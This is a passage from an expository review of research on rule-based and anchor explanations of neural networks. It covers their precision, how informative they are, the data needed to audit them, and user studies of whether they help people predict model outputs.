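Chen and colleagues describe the region by a quadratic inequality, $x^\top W x + v^\top x + b \le 0$, which can represent ellipsoids and other curved shapes. A mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature determines which features the inequality uses. Yes-or-no membership provides no gradient for training, so they replace it with a smooth score and adjust the region, the mask and, where needed, the output range together. After training, they keep the features whose mask value is above 0.5.

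To estimate the sufficiency and necessity scores, they take the selected features from one record and the rest from another, much as Anchors does for tables. This helps separate features that affect the output from those that are only correlated with it. If the network ignores the selected features, the output depends only on the second record. The two scores then add up to 1, so their product is at most 0.25.

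The method was tested on small networks with two hidden layers, trained on four datasets: edible and poisonous mushrooms, genuine and fraudulent websites (Phishing), and two sets of credit records (GMSC and German Credit). The table shows average scores on test data and the best score among 17 other methods.

| Dataset | Sufficiency | Necessity | Product | Best other product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
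| Mushroom | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| GMSC | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Phishing | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| German Credit | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.720 |

The method had the highest product on every dataset, though its lead on German Credit was no larger than the variation between runs. It was trained to maximize this product, which gave it an advantage over the others, many of which were designed for different goals. Six of the others returned only features or scores, which Chen and colleagues had to convert into boxes.

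High necessity can also be easy to achieve when the target output is rare. If a network gives that output to 2% of inputs, even a random region has a necessity of about 0.98. This may explain the GMSC results, where all 18 methods had a necessity of at least 0.978, including one with a sufficiency of 0.247.

Several rule-learning methods scored between 0.25 and 0.27 on Mushroom, close to the score for features that the network ignores. These methods learned from the network's outputs, so their rules may still predict its labels well on real mushrooms. The scores are probably low because the network combines many related features, and the few in a rule have little effect when the rest come from a different mushroom.

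The set of all inputs that produce the target output would score a perfect 1, but for a neural network this set usually has a complicated shape. Chen and colleagues use a simpler region that comes close, but their method still fitted 9,452 parameters on the Phishing data. A computer can check whether a website lies in the region in under a tenth of a millisecond, but a person would struggle to do so from the formula unless the mask had removed most of the features.

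## How much does one rule reveal about the rest of the decision function?

A rule can be true of a network without revealing most of its other decisions. What someone can infer from the rule depends on what they already know about the network. Günther and colleagues study this by comparing the decision functions that are possible before and after a person sees the explanation.

### Functions that remain possible

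Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the person considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most ten levels of splits. Each function $g$ gives an input a score between −1 and 1, and the sign of the score is the label. Seeing the score of the explained input $x_0$ narrows the set to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

Seeing the explanation further narrows the set of possible functions to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, which contains the functions in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ for which the explanation is also valid. An anchor is valid for a function if it has the stated precision for that function.

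Ruling out a few functions does not make an explanation useful, because others that behave almost identically may remain. For example, a tree's output is flat except at its splits. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ excludes only the trees with a split exactly there, and a tree with a split very slightly to one side is still possible. Günther and colleagues therefore look at behaviour on a random sample $S$ of other inputs. Write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for all the lists of scores that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can give to the sample. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

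$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0.$$

There must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a list of scores that the prediction alone allowed.

### Where the exceptions can be

Suppose a lender's classifier uses only income and approves an applicant who earns $30,000. The explanation is the anchor "if the income is between $20,000 and $40,000, the loan is approved", with a precision of 95%. If incomes are evenly spread over this range, the classifier rejects incomes covering a total of $1,000 of the $20,000 range.

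An applicant who knows that the classifier approves everyone above a single threshold can work out every decision, including those outside the range. The exceptions must be at the bottom of the range, so the threshold is $21,000. An anchor with perfect precision would reveal less here, only that the threshold is $20,000 or lower.

Suppose the applicant knows only that the classifier is a decision tree of unknown depth. Five friends earn $22,000, $27,000, $31,000, $36,000 and $39,000. A tree could reject all five by leaving a $200 gap around each income. The gaps total $1,000, so the anchor's precision is still exactly 95%. For 50 friends, the gaps could be $20 wide. Whatever labels the applicant imagines for a finite number of other people, some tree gives them those labels and keeps the anchor valid.

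If the tree is limited to three levels of splits, the anchor rules out rejecting all five friends. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, but rejecting the friends through separate gaps takes 11, one for each gap and six for the incomes around them. One gap can't cover two friends, because it would be more than $1,000 wide. Without the anchor, a tree could reject all five with three leaves by approving only people who earn close to $30,000.

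Günther and colleagues prove the general result for any number of numerical features.

| Possible classifiers | Precision between 0% and 100% | Precision of exactly 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trees of limited depth | Informative | Informative |
| Trees of any depth | Uninformative | Informative |

The proof for trees of any depth follows the example. Given a sample and a list of labels for it, a tree can put a tiny box around each input that should be an exception. The boxes can be small enough to fit within the share of exceptions that the precision allows, and the tree can add exceptions elsewhere in the region until the precision is exactly right. Perfect precision leaves no room for such boxes, but if the tree can have any depth, the anchor still restricts labels only inside its own region.

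Limiting a tree's depth may help only in theory. The proof for limited depth uses samples large enough to put at least one point in every leaf, and a tree with 20 levels can have more than a million leaves.

Adding anchors that don't overlap does not help, because the same construction works in each region separately. Overlapping anchors can reveal more. Suppose a second anchor for approval covers incomes from $20,000 to $60,000, again evenly spread, with a precision of 97.5%. Its exceptions also make up $1,000 of the income range, and the original anchor already accounts for all of them. The classifier must therefore approve everyone who earns between $40,000 and $60,000. This deduction requires exact precisions, but the Anchors search only estimates them.

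### Possible labels and likely ones

The tree that rejects all five friends is possible, but its exceptions would have to fall exactly on their incomes. If the five were drawn at random from the anchor's range, the chance that a given classifier rejects them all would be $0.05^5$, or about one in 3.2 million, wherever its exceptions are. The anchor is still uninformative by the definition, which depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. By the same definition, a perfect rule that applies to one input in a billion is informative.

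Günther and colleagues argue that a good explanation must be informative, though being informative is not enough to make it good. This requirement is too strict for someone who only needs to be right most of the time, such as a bank estimating how many of next month's applicants the classifier will approve. It is more reasonable for an applicant who wants to be sure about one case, since anyone who satisfies a rule that holds 95% of the time might be an exception. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to future work.

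The result also assumes numerical features with a continuous distribution, so that exceptions can be as small as necessary. When the features have only a few values, an imperfect rule can be very revealing. In the earlier example of the farmers, the network sorted working hours into four ranges, and the rule had a precision of 96% on the altered copies. Only 4% of people worked over 60 hours. If each of the other ranges contained more than 4% of people, anyone who knew these shares could tell that the exceptions were exactly the people who worked over 60 hours.

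### From trees to neural networks

The anchor theorem covers decision trees, and nobody has proved it for neural networks. The same construction would probably work for ReLU networks of unlimited size. With one input, three hidden units are enough to make a spike as narrow as required:

$$\text{ReLU}(x-c+w) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-c) + \text{ReLU}(x-c-w).$$

This function is zero except within a distance $w$ of $c$. Subtracting a large enough multiple of it from the score creates a narrow gap like those around the friends' incomes. A network of fixed size, like a tree of fixed depth, can make only a limited number of gaps, but the limit may be very large.

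Knowing how smooth the function is would help. Günther and colleagues prove results about smooth functions for other kinds of explanation. A gradient is informative if the person knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change, but not if they know only that the function is differentiable and how steep it can be. An example of an input with a different label becomes informative if the person knows its score $s$ and that scores change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Every input closer than $|s|/L$ to the example must then have the same label as the example.

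For the lender's anchor, suppose the score changes by at most 0.4 for each $1,000 of income. An applicant with a score of −0.8 would then be in the middle of a rejected range at least $4,000 wide, but the anchor allows only $1,000 of exceptions. Nobody in the anchor's range can have a score below −0.2, except within $500 of its ends. The anchor therefore rules out confident rejections, but it still allows the five narrow gaps if the scores in them are only just below zero. A proof of local robustness is stronger because it gives a small region with perfect precision, which is informative for any class of functions that could have assigned other labels there.

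Narrow exceptions may be rare in practice, since trained networks are not arbitrary functions and their anchors had few exceptions among real records in the 2018 experiments. But this is evidence about typical behaviour, and certainty about one network would require a proved limit for that network.

Work on simpler models shows how much it helps to know the type of model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether changing a particular feature, such as gender, can change a classifier's decision. The auditor knows that the classifier is linear, chooses inputs to submit, and receives a label and an explanation for each. If the explanation is the nearest input with a different label, one query is enough, because the line between the two inputs points in the direction of the classifier's weights. The feature therefore matters exactly when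 its value differs between the two inputs.

Anchors help less reliably. In the worst case, an anchor contains only multiples of the explained input, and even perfect precision adds no information, because a linear classifier without an intercept gives all positive multiples of an input the same label. More typical anchors did help on the Adult data, where an auditor who used points from inside each anchor as extra labelled examples needed less than half as many queries to estimate the weights equally well. However, Yadav and colleagues made these anchors by drawing a box of fixed volume around each query and using only the points in it that had the same label as the query, not by running the Anchors search.

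They also tested decision trees, using each input's path as the explanation. For a tree of depth nine trained on Adult, the auditor needed an average of 11 queries to find that the tree used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. The auditor stops as soon as gender appears on a path. This could cause false alarms, because a tree can test a feature without the result ever affecting a label.

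### When the explanations may be false

These results all assume that the explanation is true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, drops this assumption. A company that screens job applications, for instance, might invent explanations that make its decisions look fair. Applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they received and check them for consistency, but they could not choose new inputs or inspect the model.

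In this framework, an explanation of an input $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match $f$ there. For an anchor, $g_x$ gives every input in the region the same label. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define three quantities:

- The local loss is the probability that $g_x$ and $f$ disagree on an input drawn from $R_x$. For an anchor, it is one minus the precision.
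- The local mass is the coverage of $R_x$.
- The locality, $\lambda$, is the smallest local mass of any explanation the method gives.

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ and estimates the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. This share is more useful than an average, because an average local loss of 5% could mean that every anchor is wrong about 5% of its region or that one anchor in 20 is wrong about almost all of its region. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the share is 0% in the first case and 5% in the second.

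An explanation could pass this audit and still be untrustworthy, because the company could choose rules that are true but misleading. For example, a rule could name a harmless feature that usually accompanies the one the model relies on.

### Why small regions need so much data

Estimating an anchor's precision requires records that satisfy the anchor, and small regions contain few of them. An auditor with many anchors could pool the evidence, but a little evidence about each anchor may not show how precision varies among them. Suppose the auditor has one test record for each region, and the classifier's prediction differs from the anchor's for a tenth of the records. Every anchor might have a precision of 90%, or half might have a precision of 100% and the other half 80%. The data would look the same in both cases, but no anchor would have a precision below 85% in the first case, and half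 would in the second.

Two records per region would help show whether precision varies between regions. Both records would disagree with the anchor in 1% of regions if every region has 90% precision, and in 2% if half have 80% precision and the other half 100%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder cases, in which the data look the same until some regions contain many more records.

They use these cases to prove a lower bound. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the auditor's tolerance around the threshold, as a fraction of $\gamma$, and $\epsilon_2$ the acceptable error in the estimated share. Write $\epsilon$ for the larger of the two. For any auditor, there are a classifier and a set of anchor-like explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of records is at most

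$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When the tolerances are small, this grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

A simple auditor achieves the same dependence on $\lambda$. It sets aside some of the explanations to check and uses all the remaining records to test them, counting only regions with enough matches. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs

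$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

records. The same records can test many explanations, so checking more of them does not multiply the cost.

The table applies this to two sizes of region. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 matching records are enough to estimate one anchor's precision to within five points with 95% confidence. The last column uses the constants from the proof of the upper bound. In that column, the auditor estimates the share of anchors with precision below 90%, also to within five points with 95% confidence, and may count an anchor either way if its precision is between 88% and 92%.

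| Probability of the region | Records per match, on average | To check one anchor | Enough for the full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 738,000 | 280 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 738 billion | 280 trillion |

A large company might have 738,000 records, but 738 billion is about 90 times the number of people alive. The full audit's figures are sufficient, but a better method might need far fewer records. The lower bound is much smaller, at about 7 million records for a region of one in a billion and tolerances of 0.01, using the constants in its proof. One reason is that pooling helps a little. If a billion equally likely regions cover the input space, a million records already include about 500 pairs that fall in the same region. The lower bound does not formally apply to regions of 1 in 1,000, because the proof requires $\lambda$ to be less than $\epsilon_2^2$,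 which is at most about 1 in 2,300.

Locality also depends only on the smallest region, even if hardly anyone receives that explanation. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) instead measure how many separate regions there are, using $\alpha$, the size of the largest group of inputs in which none satisfies another's rule. They show that about $\alpha/\epsilon$ labelled records, apart from logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the average label in each input's region with a mean squared error of $\epsilon$. If the auditor knows nothing about the classifier, no method can do much better.

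Bressan and colleagues also prove that inputs whose regions have a probability of at most $\lambda$ make up at most $2\lambda\alpha$ of the population. For example, if $\alpha$ is 100, at most 2% of inputs can have regions with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, and the auditor could leave them out with little effect on the result. But a method that gives most people their own small region has a large $\alpha$, and they agree that auditing it takes a lot of data.

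### Anchors on tables and on images

The Anchors search looks for rules with large coverage, so its rules for tabular data may be practical to audit. At the average coverage of the 2018 anchors for neural networks, finding 738 matches would take about 4,400 records on Lending and 67,000 on Recidivism. Some anchors are much narrower than average and would need more records. For a text anchor such as "contains *superb*", with a coverage of 2%, finding that many matches would take about 37,000 reviews.

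For images, the anchor search measures coverage only on altered copies of the image being explained. A real photograph satisfies the anchor only if it has the same pixels in the same patches, which almost never happens. Even if a random photograph had an independent one in ten chance of matching each of nine patches, its chance of matching all nine would be one in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that such anchors are practically impossible to audit from ordinary decisions, although they did not measure the size of the regions.

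An explanation that uses a linear model inside a ball may have to cover a tiny region to be accurate. One proof of this uses data that lie on three nested spheres, with a classifier that gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any such explanation of a point on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers a region that contains a random data point with probability at most $3^{1-d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that probability is less than one in a billion.

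### What access to the model changes

As Yadav and colleagues point out, an auditor who can submit inputs can draw them from inside the anchor and compare their labels with the rule, rather than wait for matching records to turn up. The number of queries then depends only on the accuracy required. For an error of five percentage points, 738 queries are enough, whether the region's probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

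The auditor still needs a way to draw those inputs from the right distribution. This is easy for the altered copies that Anchors uses, but much harder for realistic photographs that contain exactly the patches in the rule. An auditor with query access can therefore confirm the search's reported precision without learning how the rule performs on real images.

Checking explanations can also take more queries than auditing without them. Suppose the auditor only wants to know whether a feature ever changes the decision. They can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least 5% of such pairs get different labels, 59 pairs (118 queries) will include one with 95% probability. Verifying a single anchor to within five percentage points takes 738 queries. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the anchors if the company is likely to lie about them.

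With access to the network's weights, a solver could look for exceptions or prove that there are none, at least for small networks. Access would also address a form of cheating that queries cannot detect, in which the company answers the auditor with a different model from the one it uses. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the company could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries.

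## Do people predict a network better after seeing its rules?

An auditor can measure a rule's precision even if nobody understands the rule. To measure what people learn from it, researchers test simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's outputs. In forward simulation, people see explanations and then predict the model's labels for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's label and an explanation, then predict the model's label for an altered version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests of this kind in 2017, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual version to explanations of language models.

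Precision can't replace such a test, because people can misread an accurate rule. In the running example, someone who applies "contains *superb*, therefore positive" only to reviews with that word is right 95% of the time. Someone who also wrongly concludes that all reviews without "superb" are negative would predict 5,180 of the 10,000 labels correctly, or 52%, which is barely better than guessing.

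### Students who could decline to answer

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student saw anchors for one dataset (Adult or Recidivism) and LIME explanations for the other. They looked at ten of a classifier's predictions without explanations, then predicted its labels for ten random test records. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. They also predicted how a neural network would answer 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing explanations.

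The students were supposed to predict only when they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Ribeiro and colleagues call the share of cases a student predicted "coverage", and the share of those predictions that were right "precision". The table shows results before any explanation and after the first round. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the approximate share of all cases the students predicted correctly.

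| Task | Explanation | Precision | Coverage | Correct, of all cases | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% | 29.8 |
| Adult | LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28.5 |
| Adult | Anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Recidivism | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 53% | 35.7 |
| Recidivism | LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Recidivism | Anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% | 14.4 |
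| First picture | None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 24% | 18.7 |
| First picture | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 41% | 8.6 |
| First picture | Anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Second picture | None | 68.4% | 30.8% | 21% | 13.9 |
| Second picture | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 41% | 11.1 |
| Second picture | Anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 27% | 3.7 |

When students with anchors made a prediction, they were right at least 93% of the time, and they answered faster than students with LIME. But they declined to predict so often that students with LIME got more cases right on all four tasks. After a second explanation, LIME users became slightly more precise than anchor users on Adult (89.9% against 87.4%) and still made more predictions. On Recidivism, anchor users' precision stayed at 95.8% while LIME users' fell to 72.9%.

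Students made predictions for 43% of Adult test records after seeing one anchor, which is surprisingly high because the average Adult anchor in the same paper's simulation applied to between 8% and 11%. Either the study used unusually broad anchors or the students also made predictions outside them.

Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two were also more precise with anchors, although they expected the opposite.

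### When everyone has to answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) did not let participants decline to make a prediction. They tested five explanation methods on neural networks that predicted either sentiment in film reviews or income in the Adult data. The methods were anchors, LIME, a path of edits that changes the label, a comparison with a similar known example (the "prototype" method), and a combination of all four. The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers.

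In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its labels for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. Any improvement in the second round should therefore come from the explanations or from repeating the task.

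The table shows how accuracy changed with anchors, in percentage points. The top two rows and the bottom two rows split the same 396 answers in different ways. The starting accuracy is an average over all five methods.

| Part of the test | Accuracy before | Change with anchors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| Income records | 70.7% | +5.0 | −3.6 to +13.6 |
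| Forward simulation | 69.7% | +0.9 | −9.6 to +11.3 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 63.1% | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |

Every interval includes zero, so the study did not establish that anchors help. It didn't rule out a useful improvement either, because only a few people tested each method on each dataset. Two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11.3 points, and the prototype method raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. At the 5% level, 20 comparisons would produce one significant result on average even if no explanation had any effect.

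Conclusions about anchors differ partly because Ribeiro and colleagues did not penalize students for answering "I don't know". If the students had tossed a coin each time instead, seeing one anchor would have raised their accuracy over all records from 54% to 72% on Adult but lowered it from 71% to 62% on Recidivism, even though precision rose on both. People would probably guess better than a coin, but a rule that covers few inputs can't help them much on the rest.

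Hase and Bansal also balanced the test inputs so that the network was right about half and wrong about half. Their income network is 83.5% accurate, so someone who guessed each person's true income would predict the network's label for 83.5% of random records without learning anything about the network, but for only 50% of the balanced inputs.

Memory may also matter, because people in the forward test could not look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned.

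Anchors have a different weakness in the counterfactual test, because an anchor gives no prediction for a sentence that lacks its words. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The altered sentence, which the network labelled negative, replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, so the anchor no longer applied. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 people predicted the new label correctly after seeing an explanation.

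### Rules on the screen and rules from memory

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found a clearer benefit from rules, but only when people could see them. They trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines from six features, then explained each network as a whole. One group of participants saw a decision tree of two or three levels, another saw the weights of a linear model, and a third saw a mixture of both. The 340 participants made predictions with the explanation on the screen in some trials and hidden in others.

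With the tree visible, people predicted the network's label correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. With the tree hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both. Hiding the linear weights made no significant difference. On wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned the weights (72.3%) rather than the tree (63.9%). On mushrooms, people who could see the explanation did better with the tree (78.7%) than with the weights (65.6%).

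These results fit the complaints about memory in the 2020 study, but they don't measure the benefit of rules over no explanation, because every participant had seen an explanation in other trials. They also cover only people who could read the explanations, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, nearly half of the total, who failed a comprehension test.

People did worse with rules when they had to change one feature so that the network's prediction changed. On wine, they succeeded 26.8% of the time with the tree and 43.6% with the weights. On mushrooms, the difference was not significant. People who had the tree made smaller changes, probably because they aimed for its thresholds. The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the inputs in the study, but the network's label may change at a different value from the tree's threshold. For example, if the tree labels a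 wine good above 11% alcohol and the network does so above 11.6%, raising the alcohol from 10.8% to 11.1% changes the tree's label but not the network's.

### Misjudging highlighted words

A highlight needs more interpretation than a rule. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features of a word affect how important it looks. In the study, 50 people each saw 150 short reviews in which every word was shaded red, supposedly according to its importance to a sentiment classifier, though the shades were random. For one word in each review, they rated how important it had been to the classifier on a scale from 1 to 7.

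The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but participants also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. In the running example, a reader might therefore give "not" less weight than "superb" even if both had the same shade. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed the model's reasons with their own. One participant gave a red full stop a low rating because they didn't see why a full stop would matter.

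Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies, one on fact-checking in German and one with scores computed from a real sentiment model. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but a word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German one. Showing the scores as bars instead of shading removed the effect of length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of word length on Wikipedia text, with both random and SHAP scores.

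Those experiments tested how people read a highlight, but not whether they could use it to predict a model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could predict a curve's label when part of the curve was highlighted. Each curve contained a peak or valley that determined its label, and random peaks and valleys that looked similar. The highlight showed which part mattered but not which label it led to. The labels came from this fixed rule instead of a trained network, so the researchers could control exactly how much of the highlight was in the right place.

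The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more.

| Highlight in the right place | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Chance accuracy was 50%, so highlights that were 70% correct were almost useless to most people. The difference between highlights that were 100% correct and 85% correct was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, some people scored well and others stayed near chance. Some of those who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern.

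Earlier studies using images found no clear link between how correct an explanation was and how well people predicted the model. Baer and colleagues suggest that people in those studies could rely on what they recognized in the pictures. People could not do this with the curves, which makes the curves a better test of the highlights but a less realistic task.

### More agreement without more accuracy

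People can also feel they understand a model when they can't predict it. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based explanations, example-based explanations and no explanation for a system that advised on insulin doses. The system followed a few fixed rules and was not a neural network. The rule-based explanations named the deciding factor, such as the temperature, and the values at which the advice would change.

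In an experiment with 45 people, those who saw rules were better at naming the factor behind the system's advice in new situations, and felt they understood the system better, than people without explanations. They were not significantly better at predicting the advice. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. But how well people thought they understood the system was also unrelated to how well they predicted its advice.

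Delaunay found a similar mismatch in a study of 280 people who saw a model's predictions of obesity or reoffending. For obesity predictions, rules were the best of three kinds of explanation at helping people identify the features the explanation had named. People's ratings of their understanding did not correlate with how well they identified those features. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly.

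A second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, with another 45 people, tested whether explanations lead to better decisions. People had to decide whether to follow the system's advice, which was now right only two-thirds of the time. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved their decisions, but both made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did. The evidence that rules increased how often people followed the advice is borderline, with a p-value of 0.049 after the exclusion of one person who had rarely followed it.

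Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did not find this effect in a larger study. They gave 286 people multiple-choice questions, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was right about 70% of the time. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation, including a small decision tree, and an eighth saw none. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, trust or how often they accepted the agent's suggestions. The questions were mostly about common sense, so people could often judge the answers themselves, which is harder with an insulin dose.
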